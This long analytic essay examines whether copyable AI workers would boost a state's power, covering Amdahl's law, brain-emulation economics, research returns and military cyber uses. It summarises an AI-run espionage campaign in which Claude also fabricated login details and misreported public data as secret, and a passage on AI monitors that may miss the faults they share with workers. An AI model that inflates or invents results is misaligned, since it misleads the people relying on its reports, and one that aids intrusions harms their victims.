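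A cyber intrusion is near the top of the table. The intruder examines a system, tries a weakness, reads the response and chooses the next move. Each step depends on the one before, so extra copies cannot simply divide the steps among themselves. Faster thinking helps more, because the target often responds in a fraction of a second and thinking takes up most of the time. Shipbuilding is near the bottom, because shipyards have to cut steel, weld it, fit equipment and hold sea trials. If design and planning took up one year of a ten-year programme, thinking 50 times faster would save a little under a year.

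Human work can also be the part that doesn't speed up. When OpenAI's own systems fail, it uses its Ultrafast setting to read logs and look for the cause, while engineers remain responsible for judgment and for releasing the fix. If the analysis used to take an hour and the engineers need ten minutes to approve the repair, making the analysis 14 times faster cuts the whole response from 70 minutes to about 14, and the engineers take ten of those.

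Amdahl's formula assumes that a project keeps the same steps, but a faster thinker might change them. If better analysis before each test halved the number of tests the weapons project needed, the project would take 11.6 days and go almost nine times faster. Planners should apply the limit in the table only to projects whose steps stay the same, since a redesigned project could beat it.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. The example shows how vulnerable a weapon that is slow to build could be, but a tenfold acceleration is a lot to assume. If it came only from thinking 50 times faster, experiments, construction and sea trials could make up no more than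 about 8% of the time that sensor research takes now.

### Whether faster decisions win wars

Some military thinkers treat deciding quickly as a way to win. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation while its opponent is still responding to the last change, so the opponent's orders arrive out of date. AI could speed up the deciding and the part of observing that consists of reading reports.

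Speed might also let a side plan more steps ahead before a fixed deadline. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later, as can happen when an army reorganises its supply lines. A side that can reliably think past that point can set traps its opponent cannot avoid. Pruet and colleagues expect this advantage to come in jumps, whenever planning depth passes the depth of a typical trap. But each extra step multiplies the possibilities to consider. If every step offers ten options and the planner examines all of them, thinking 50 times faster lets it plan less than two steps further ahead. A planner good enough to discard most options early would gain more.

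Other steps often take longer than the decision itself. Suppose reconnaissance reports take six hours to reach a headquarters, the staff need an hour to decide, and the troops need three hours to move. Making the decision 50 times faster cuts the cycle from ten hours to about nine. If the headquarters then has to wait an hour for a minister's approval, the cycle takes about ten hours again.

Deciding more often on the same information also produces more mistakes. A system that errs once in a hundred decisions makes a mistake about every two days if it decides twice an hour, and every hour if it decides a hundred times an hour. If a supervisor takes half an hour to notice a mistake, the faster system will have made 50 more decisions by then, some of which may be based on it. An army could instead use the speed to check each decision more thoroughly. That would catch some errors, but it couldn't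 make up for a missing report, and extra reasoning did not remove the errors that copies shared in the Hanabi experiments.

Mistakes are most dangerous when an adversary reacts to them just as fast. If one side's system takes an exercise for an attack and the other side's system responds within seconds, each response seems to confirm the other side's fear before anyone has looked at the evidence. Pruet and colleagues warn that fast decisions can cause this kind of escalation, and the officials they interviewed also feared that AI would make it politically easier to go to war. A government that insists on human approval may worry about losing to one that doesn't. If both drop the requirement, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to correct an error. Slowness can help keep the peace, because a state that believes it has time to answer a rival's advance has less reason to strike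 first.

The case for speed is strongest in cyber defence, where new information arrives immediately and a commander can authorise limited, reversible actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected computer from its network. The case is much weaker in a nuclear crisis, where a false alarm could be fatal and leaders may badly want another ten minutes to find out whether the warning is real.

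## Emulated people as copyable workers

Robin Hanson worked out much of the economics of copyable workers in 1994, when no computer program could do a lawyer's or an engineer's job. He assumed that such workers would be emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains.

Emulation would take three steps. Engineers would first scan a preserved brain, probably by cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each one, to find its nerve cells (neurons) and the connections between them (synapses). They would then model how each kind of cell responds to the signals it receives. Finally, they would run the model on a computer that updates all the cells together, and connect the model to substitutes for eyes, ears and hands.

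Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Engineers who understood brain cells could likewise copy an intelligent person without understanding intelligence. The effects of emulation were also easier to predict than those of an AI designed from scratch. An emulated lawyer would have a lawyer's skills and ordinary human wishes, so Hanson could apply standard labour economics.

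### Wages near the cost of hardware

An emulated contract lawyer may agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to cover its hardware and have a life worth living. Somebody else could pay for the copy, or the copy could borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, she has reason to allow another copy, and each copy pushes the wage down. Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to lower wages this way, and a large share of all lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

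Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimated that almost all wages would fall to at most roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. If hardware and utilities cost $10,000 a year, an engineer who now earns $150,000 would earn $40,000 or less. Total wealth would still rise, and most of the gain would go to whoever owned the hardware or had lent the money for it.

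The emulated population could grow as fast as factories built hardware and lenders financed it. Hanson expected the economy to double every few weeks, partly because factories can already produce their own mass in goods in about that time. He thought this growth would come mainly from factories making workers as quickly as they make machines, and that faster minds would add little. At one doubling every three weeks, the economy of a country that started six months before its rival would have grown about 400-fold by the time the rival began. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and a shortage of electricity or metals could slow the growth.

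Hanson wrote in 1994 that there seemed to be "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the change and the general risks of upheaval. He saw soldiers with backups as another form of cheap labour, which does not determine whether attack costs more than defence. He thought a ban on emulations would make matters worse, because some country would eventually develop them anyway, and the longer that took, the cheaper computers would be and the more sudden the change.

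The choice of whom to scan could also have lasting effects, because if scanning were expensive and copying cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose humble, uncomplaining workaholics, so a world of emulations would be less recognisably human than the one Hanson describes.

### Shulman's argument about loyalty

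Shulman went further than Hanson and argued that copies of the right person could work together in ways no human organisation can. His argument has five premises.

1. Freedom to delete copies makes them more productive. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman guessed that this would multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
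2. Some people would accept deletion. They might believe that they survive as long as a very similar copy does, and regard the loss of one copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. The employer needs to find only a few such people.
3. Examiners can vet all the copies by vetting one. They can put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect the software directly. If they replace each copy with a fresh one after a limited time, its loyalties have little chance to change.
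4. Workers who share stable aims can cooperate without contracts, courts or close supervision. Shulman called such a group a superorganism. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of the same trusted person.
5. Competition favours these groups. They can outbid less productive emulations for hardware, and countries that allow them outgrow countries that do not.

The fifth premise implies a race between states. Governments that had banned emulations might lift the ban for fear of falling behind, and a state with a large enough lead could disarm the others. Shulman also thought superorganisms would be more willing to fight. He imagined a surprise attack that completely destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard those deaths as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could treat them as routine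 deletions and rebuild with the spoils.

The example is weaker than it looks, because retaliation on that scale would presumably also destroy most of the attacker's computers, power stations and chip factories. With the enemy completely destroyed, the attacker might have few spoils to rebuild with, and any third country would now be far stronger by comparison. Hanson's later book similarly argues that emulations would have little reason to fear death in a war but would still fear the destruction it caused.

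Shulman also saw a possible benefit for arms control. Two distrustful states could form inspection teams from copies of each side's trusted people. The teams could look anywhere but would send out only short public messages, and they would regularly be reset to a saved state, erasing their memory of what they had seen. Each state could then admit inspectors without giving away military secrets.

### Hanson's reply

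Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that both evolution and human organisations have achieved strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. He took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain. Values may not be stored in a separate part of the mind where an examiner can check them. Even perfectly shared values do not guarantee good coordination, since two copies of one general could give conflicting orders if they had read different reports.

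Hanson also thought that constantly returning emulations to a saved state would be costly. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who insists on a single version gets a worker who is decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist copy would be. Hanson argued that most of the gains Shulman described are available through property, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before copying that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

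Hanson conceded that copies would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, and therefore expected somewhat larger organisations. His objections count heavily against the idea of a single superorganism running the world, but less against the idea of a government using copies as a few thousand reliable intelligence officers or palace guards, since no court can enforce a contract not to stage a coup. In weapons research, returning workers to a saved state seems a more serious problem, because they would lose knowledge built up over years.

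### A thousand copies of one weapons designer

A state that scanned its best missile designer could run a thousand copies of her. Every copy would be as good as the best person available, unlike a thousand trained engineers. If the work required six months of study in a new field, one copy could study and the state could then copy her, while a thousand engineers would need 500 years of study between them. One security investigation would cover the whole staff, and any copy could take over another's notes with little explanation.

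But the copies are all missile designers, and the project also needs metallurgists, programmers and people who notice what designers overlook. Hanson expected large families of copies to suffer from less diverse thinking. They would probably also share errors, as copies of an AI model do. The example also assumes the state has a great deal of hardware. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), emulating one human brain would take something like an entire data centre, so the first state to succeed might be able to run only a handful of copies.

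Copying also changes the risk of betrayal. If each of a thousand engineers has an independent 1% chance of betraying the state, about ten will probably do so and at least one almost certainly will, but the project survives. If the engineers are instead copies of one person and all decide alike, there is a 99% chance that none defects and a 1% chance that all of them do. Copies are therefore better at keeping a secret, but the state could lose its entire design staff in one day. Copies would grow less alike as they had different experiences. Resetting them to a saved version would undo this, but it would also restore the risk that they all defect together.

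Consent raises a similar problem. The designer may agree to the scan, which Hanson expected to be destructive at first, but the copies have to live with the result. If the first copy refuses to work, the other 999 probably will too. The state could restart a copy and try a different argument each time until one succeeds, or use drugs or torture. Hanson did not advocate such experiments, but thought somebody would run them if they worked. He also warned that treating emulations as property would make revolt more likely. Designers who resented their position could do subtle damage, since few other people could check their work.

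Theft might be the worst risk. A rival that copies an emulated designer's file gains as many designers as it can run, rather than the one it would gain by luring away a human engineer. It also gains every secret she knew when the state saved her. It can question her repeatedly, erasing her memory of each failed attempt. It can also look for an argument or threat that turns her against that state, and then use it on the copies still working there.

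Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that much of the danger depends on whether computers can be secured. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and open research would make it safer. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, and openness may add to the danger. An intruder who seized a data centre could fill it with their own emulated workers, so a state could suddenly lose its lead, and one that feared this might attack first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats it as unsettled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, partly because tools that find software flaws help both.

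Like Hanson, Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. On that view, it would be safer for the first emulation to need a whole data centre than to arrive when a data centre could run a million of them.

### What carries over to trained AI models

Most of the economics of emulations also applies to AI models. Competition should push the price of their work towards the cost of running them, and their number can grow as fast as the supply of chips. Operators already use them much as Shulman proposed to use emulations, by starting a session for a task, ending it afterwards and starting the next one from the same weights. One round of tests covers every copy, but copies can also share a flaw, and the file can be stolen.

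The argument about loyalty applies less well to AI models, because it depends on copying someone the state already knows. An emulation would inherit the person's memories, personality and values, which is why *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) urges great care over whom to scan first. A designer chosen for scanning may have served her country for thirty years, whereas developers have to infer an AI model's aims from its training and its behaviour in tests. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects the practical difference between emulations and general AI to be modest, since employers would choose robot-like people to copy. That may be true of how they behave at work, but an AI model would still have no record of service.

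AI models also improve faster than emulated people would. Hanson assumed that engineers could make only limited adjustments to an emulated brain, so a state would gain mostly by adding hardware or finding better people to scan. AI developers replace their best models within months, which gives states more chances to extend a lead or overtake a rival.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has emulated any animal in a way researchers accept as faithful. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table combines the report's findings with the Allen Institute's and more recent results.

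| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | Reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Navigate by smell in a simulated body |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex (120,000 neurons) | Cover single brain regions |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Run at full size with estimated wiring |

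Scanning has advanced furthest. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. With more than 166,000 neurons, it is the largest such map to date. AI traced the cells, but people spent years checking its work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish maps cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. The images alone would take up at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

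Modelling is harder, because a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how cells behave. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a fly's wiring in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources placed around it, compared with 18% when the experimenters shuffled the connections, so the wiring matters. But the signal for an escape jump did not reach the muscles until they added a link for an electrical connection missing from the map, and two cells that inhibit their neighbours in a real fly excited them in the model.

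Researchers could fill such gaps by recording living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Tuthill and colleagues (*The digital sphinx*, 2026) connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly despite having a worm's brain. After the September map inspired videos of virtual flies playing video games, Mineault (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026) pointed out that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run all the way from the senses to movement.

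Computers can already run simplified models of the brain at human scale. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived the wiring from brain scans too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation tested hardware and software but did not copy any person's brain.

The startup Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes only a coarse mouse emulation as feasible within five years. The Allen Institute expects full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. By then, governments will have had long experience with copyable AI workers.

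## What turns more workers into more results

The argument's third premise is that adding AI labour produces results that affect a state's power. Universities, companies and ministries have long been adding human researchers, and their results have generally grown more slowly than their staff. Economists describe this with a standard formula.

### Diminishing returns to researchers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a common version, which in simplified form is

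*p = k × R^λ ÷ A^φ*

Here *p* is the yearly rate at which technology improves, *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the current level of technology and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally below one, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. The exponent φ (phi) is above zero, so the same number of researchers makes slower progress as technology advances, because earlier researchers have already found the easier ideas.

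If λ is 0.5, the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, and a state with ten times its rival's researchers would progress only about 3.2 times as fast. Doubling both training and inference compute may quadruple the work done, but because of these diminishing returns, the pace of research would only double.

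Part of the loss comes from duplication. Two laboratories that make the same discovery in the same month add only one discovery to the world's knowledge. Plentiful AI labour could make this worse. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), observed that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. A government that ran all its own copies could give each one a different problem, which would raise λ, but copies of one model tend to approach problems in similar ways, which would lower it. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Speeding up researchers causes less duplication than adding more of them, because one researcher working ten times faster need not repeat her own work, while ten researchers may all try the same idea first.

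The second exponent determines how long a burst of progress lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu use measurements by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which imply that λ is about a third of φ. Suppose technology has been improving by 2% a year and a state multiplies its researchers by 100. With λ at 0.5, the rate jumps to 20%, drops below 8% within five years and returns to 2% after about 29 years. Even so, after five years the state's technology is 83% better than at the start, compared with 10% for a rival that added no researchers.

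### Substitutes and complements

The formula treats research as a single kind of work, but most projects combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot. The gain from AI then depends on whether more of one kind can make up for a shortage of the other. Two translators are substitutes, since either can do the other's work. A surgeon and an operating theatre are complements, since neither is much use alone. One production function covers both cases:

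*Y = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*Y* is the research work completed, *X* is the work done on tasks that AI can do, *Z* is the work done on the remaining tasks, and *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do. ρ (rho) is 1 when the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes and below zero when they are complements. The table shows how *Y* changes when a state does 100 times as much work on every task its AI can do.

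| How the two kinds of task combine | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 50.5 times | 100 times |
| Partial substitutes (ρ close to 0) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 2 times | 100 times |
| Strict complements (ρ far below 0) | no change | 100 times |

Laboratory research probably belongs in the lower half of the table, because a thousand new drug designs are of little use until somebody tests them. With ρ at −1, the arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law. Diminishing returns then reduce the gain further. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research work makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

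In the row for ρ = −1, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. AI that can do 90% of the tasks yields about nine times as much research, and AI that can do 99% yields fifty times as much. A country could therefore automate most of its research, see modest returns for years, and then pull far ahead of a rival whose models looked only slightly worse. But "all the tasks" includes running the experiments. Without robots or other equipment to do physical work, AI might reach the right-hand column in mathematics but not in chemistry.

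### Where checking is cheap

AI labour becomes worthwhile soonest where people or computers can check answers cheaply. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and each attempt costs $1. If checking an attempt costs one cent, a correct answer costs $101 on average. If checking takes a $1,000 laboratory test, a correct answer costs about $100,100, and making the AI free would save only $100. Raising the success rate to 10% would cut the cost by 90% in both cases. Where checks are expensive, a state therefore gains much more from a better model than from extra copies of the one it has.

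Checks also have to be accurate. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it passes about ten wrong answers for every right one, and running more copies produces more of both in the same ratio.

Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step, and people only have to check that the statement being proved is the one they had in mind. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a set of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the set covers 372 open problems, of which the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. One paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, but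 the formal statement that a person has to check is only nine lines.

The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. That is still cheap, but it is about eleven times the estimate without failures. OpenAI had earlier reported a cost of under $2,000 for each of ten results, and Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

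In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this problem by fixing the list in advance. From 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, they chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. They gave each of five AIs a budget of $300 per problem and accepted only answers written in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), at a cost of up to about $10,000 per solution, counting the failed attempts. Many cheap attempts can therefore be worthwhile even when nearly all of them fail.

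The overall change in mathematics is still enormous. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the average pace of those years. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which suit a search by many copies, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

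These results are the best evidence for the third premise, since they show AI labour making discoveries that people had failed to make for decades, but they are weaker evidence that AI labour produces power. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, although he expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. Outside code-breaking, few theorems help a state directly. Progress may also slow as the supply of good problems shrinks. Tao compared that supply to a non-renewable resource that people are mining.

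### Experiments, tacit skill and supervision

In biology, finding candidates is often easier than learning what they do. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly as many hours as one person works in ten years. In early October, the system's function was still unknown. More copies could search more databases, but finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory work.

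The novelty of the finding is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said he and his colleagues had given Claude details of their own research, and that Anthropic's result was the same as theirs. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, calling the result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

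If Mestre is right about the guidance, people did much of the harder job of deciding where the agents should search. Adding another 950 agents would then achieve little without more people who know where to send them. If the agents needed little guidance, the achievement is more impressive, but it is also an example of duplicated research. Checking for novelty is hard when rivals keep their best results unpublished, and a secret weapons programme would have the same difficulty.

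In protein design, better AI can ease the bottleneck of laboratory testing, but extra copies cannot. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a particular target, as many drugs do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of the designs from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model worked on one target, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition. At those rates, a laboratory would test an average of 2.5 AI designs to find one that works, or 27 human designs. Making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, whatever software designed them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says claude designed working protein binders*. A state with a fixed number of laboratories therefore gains from a model whose designs work more often, while more copies of the same model would only lengthen the queue for testing.

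AI also lacks some of the skill that experts pass on in person and never write down. Anthropic describes an attempt to use Claude to diagnose rare diseases, where Claude's usual approach differed substantially from a clinician's. The developers interviewed an expert, wrote down each step and taught the process to Claude, which then performed well. Every copy can use the same instructions, so they only have to be written once. But the developers needed an expert who was willing to explain the job, and a state that has never built a jet engine or a submarine may have no expert in building one.

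Better tools can make a similar difference. In another test Anthropic reports, even the strongest AI agents did not consistently retrieve virus sequences from a public database accurately enough for research. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the experimenters gave them a program that always performs the search the same way. Both problems were easy to fix once someone had noticed them, but an organisation with thousands of specialised tasks may have thousands of such problems to find.

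Supervision is harder to scale up. If a person can check 20 pieces of work a day, 1,000 copies that each produce 20 pieces a day need 1,000 human checkers. Anthropic avoids this by using automated monitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, one system examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. A state could supervise a huge AI workforce this way, but only if it trusted AI to find most of the faults in AI work. That would be risky if the monitors tended to miss the same faults as the workers.

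### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against rapid change. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption by firms and public bodies. Methods can improve very fast, while product development and adoption depend on how quickly people and institutions can change. Before a hospital can hand diagnosis to a new system that scores well in a test, it must learn how the system fails, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

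Trying AI is different from relying on it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the distinction still matters.

The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are weak evidence against this argument, because mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof without reorganising anything. Factories had to be rebuilt to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas AI agents can use the files, email and software that an office already has. But agents do not solve the hospital's liability problem, and a ministry that forbids unapproved software will not benefit from them.

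States could become unequal even if they adopt AI slowly. If institutions rather than chips are the limit, a government that changes its procedures in two years could outpace a better-equipped rival that takes ten. Institutional limits are a reason to doubt that national strength will jump suddenly, but they could make unequal results more likely between countries with similar technology.

### One company and a whole economy

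Anthropic's own figures show how fast an organisation can adopt AI when its work is mostly digital and its staff build the technology. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

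To build the measure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. IT之家 reports that more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but that Claude did none of it entirely on its own. The exact share is somewhat suspect because Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own work, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

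American productivity has changed far less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with an average increase of 2.2% a year since 1947. The Bureau's previous estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower, so the revision was larger than the difference from the long-run average. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% within the quarter, but a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

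Much of the contrast comes from how few people work at the leading AI companies, some 10,000 in a US labour force of about 165 million. If each of them did the work of 45, the country would gain the equivalent of 440,000 workers, less than 0.3% of its labour force. Even if the added work were worth four times the average, national output would rise by only about 1%.

Writing 45 times as much code also does not make a company 45 times as productive. Some of the code may be tests or experiments that nobody would have written by hand, and engineers still have to decide what to build and whether it is good enough. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26% of the company's research time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The actual gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

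National statistics mostly record what people buy and sell. A proof that OpenAI posts online for free adds almost nothing to measured output, even if many mathematicians had tried and failed to find it. A protein design may add nothing until it becomes a drug several years later. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, which is unsurprising because most AI agents work on computers and cannot assemble machines. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0%. This could be an early effect of AI, but the Bureau's figures do not separate AI from other causes.

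A state can gain power from a few organisations long before the average organisation in the country changes much. A weapons laboratory with good data, plenty of chips and staff who want to use AI might change as quickly as Anthropic has. If it also needs new test ranges, safety approvals and a factory, its pace will be closer to that of the wider economy.

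## Military and intelligence work

Armed forces and intelligence agencies employ many people who work mostly on computers, breaking into networks, reading intercepted messages, choosing targets, planning supply lines and designing weapons. AI labour should help a state most in jobs where the state has too few skilled people and little else limits the results.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations fit that description best. People who can find unknown flaws in software are rare, and private companies can usually pay them more than a government does. The work uses up no materials, and an attacker often learns at once whether an attempt succeeded.

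Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, the company found that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

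If people did 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns as they could by hand. If each target counts as one campaign, the whole operation needed only 120 to 180 important human decisions, which a few officers could make in a week.

These figures describe how much work the AI did and don't measure its success. Most of the targets kept the intruders out. Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its reports. The estimate also comes from Anthropic, which could see only the work that went through Claude. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a similar group would probably do better today.

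The group also depended on a foreign company, Anthropic, for its AI workers, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over a ten-day investigation. The scale of such operations may make them easier to notice, because at the peak the agents sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could do. A state that wants to spy with AI therefore has good reason to run the model on its own chips, even if it has to use a somewhat worse model.

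The United States has used its companies' models more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at attacking software to release to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was using it. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems.

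In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the NSA was using the model offensively and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A New York Times article from August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), is more cautious. It reports that officials described the use as "experimental" and that the agency was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

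Senator Mark Warner's much-repeated claim that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours is probably wrong. Warner said the NSA's director had told him this. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Such a test can reveal serious flaws, but the testers may start with knowledge or access that a foreign intruder would lack.

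None of these reports measures what Mythos achieved against a foreign network, so they are better evidence of how much officials value it. One official who had recently left the government said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". In August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

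A better model does not necessarily make a state safer. If rival states use the same software, a government that finds a flaw can report it to the maker, which protects everyone, or keep it secret and exploit it, which leaves its own hospitals and power companies exposed. Even if it reports the flaw, the owners of the affected systems must install each repair without interrupting their work, and an attacker running many copies of a model may find the next flaw before they finish.

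### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. Copies of an AI worker could translate every intercepted message, compare every new satellite image with the previous one, and search old files for a name that has just become important. An agency could assign a thousand copies to a neglected country on the day a crisis began there, without first finding people who speak the language.

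*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which let it do targeting work with far fewer staff. Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets in images, and passes each proposed strike from analysts to commanders to the units that fire. The corps tested it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

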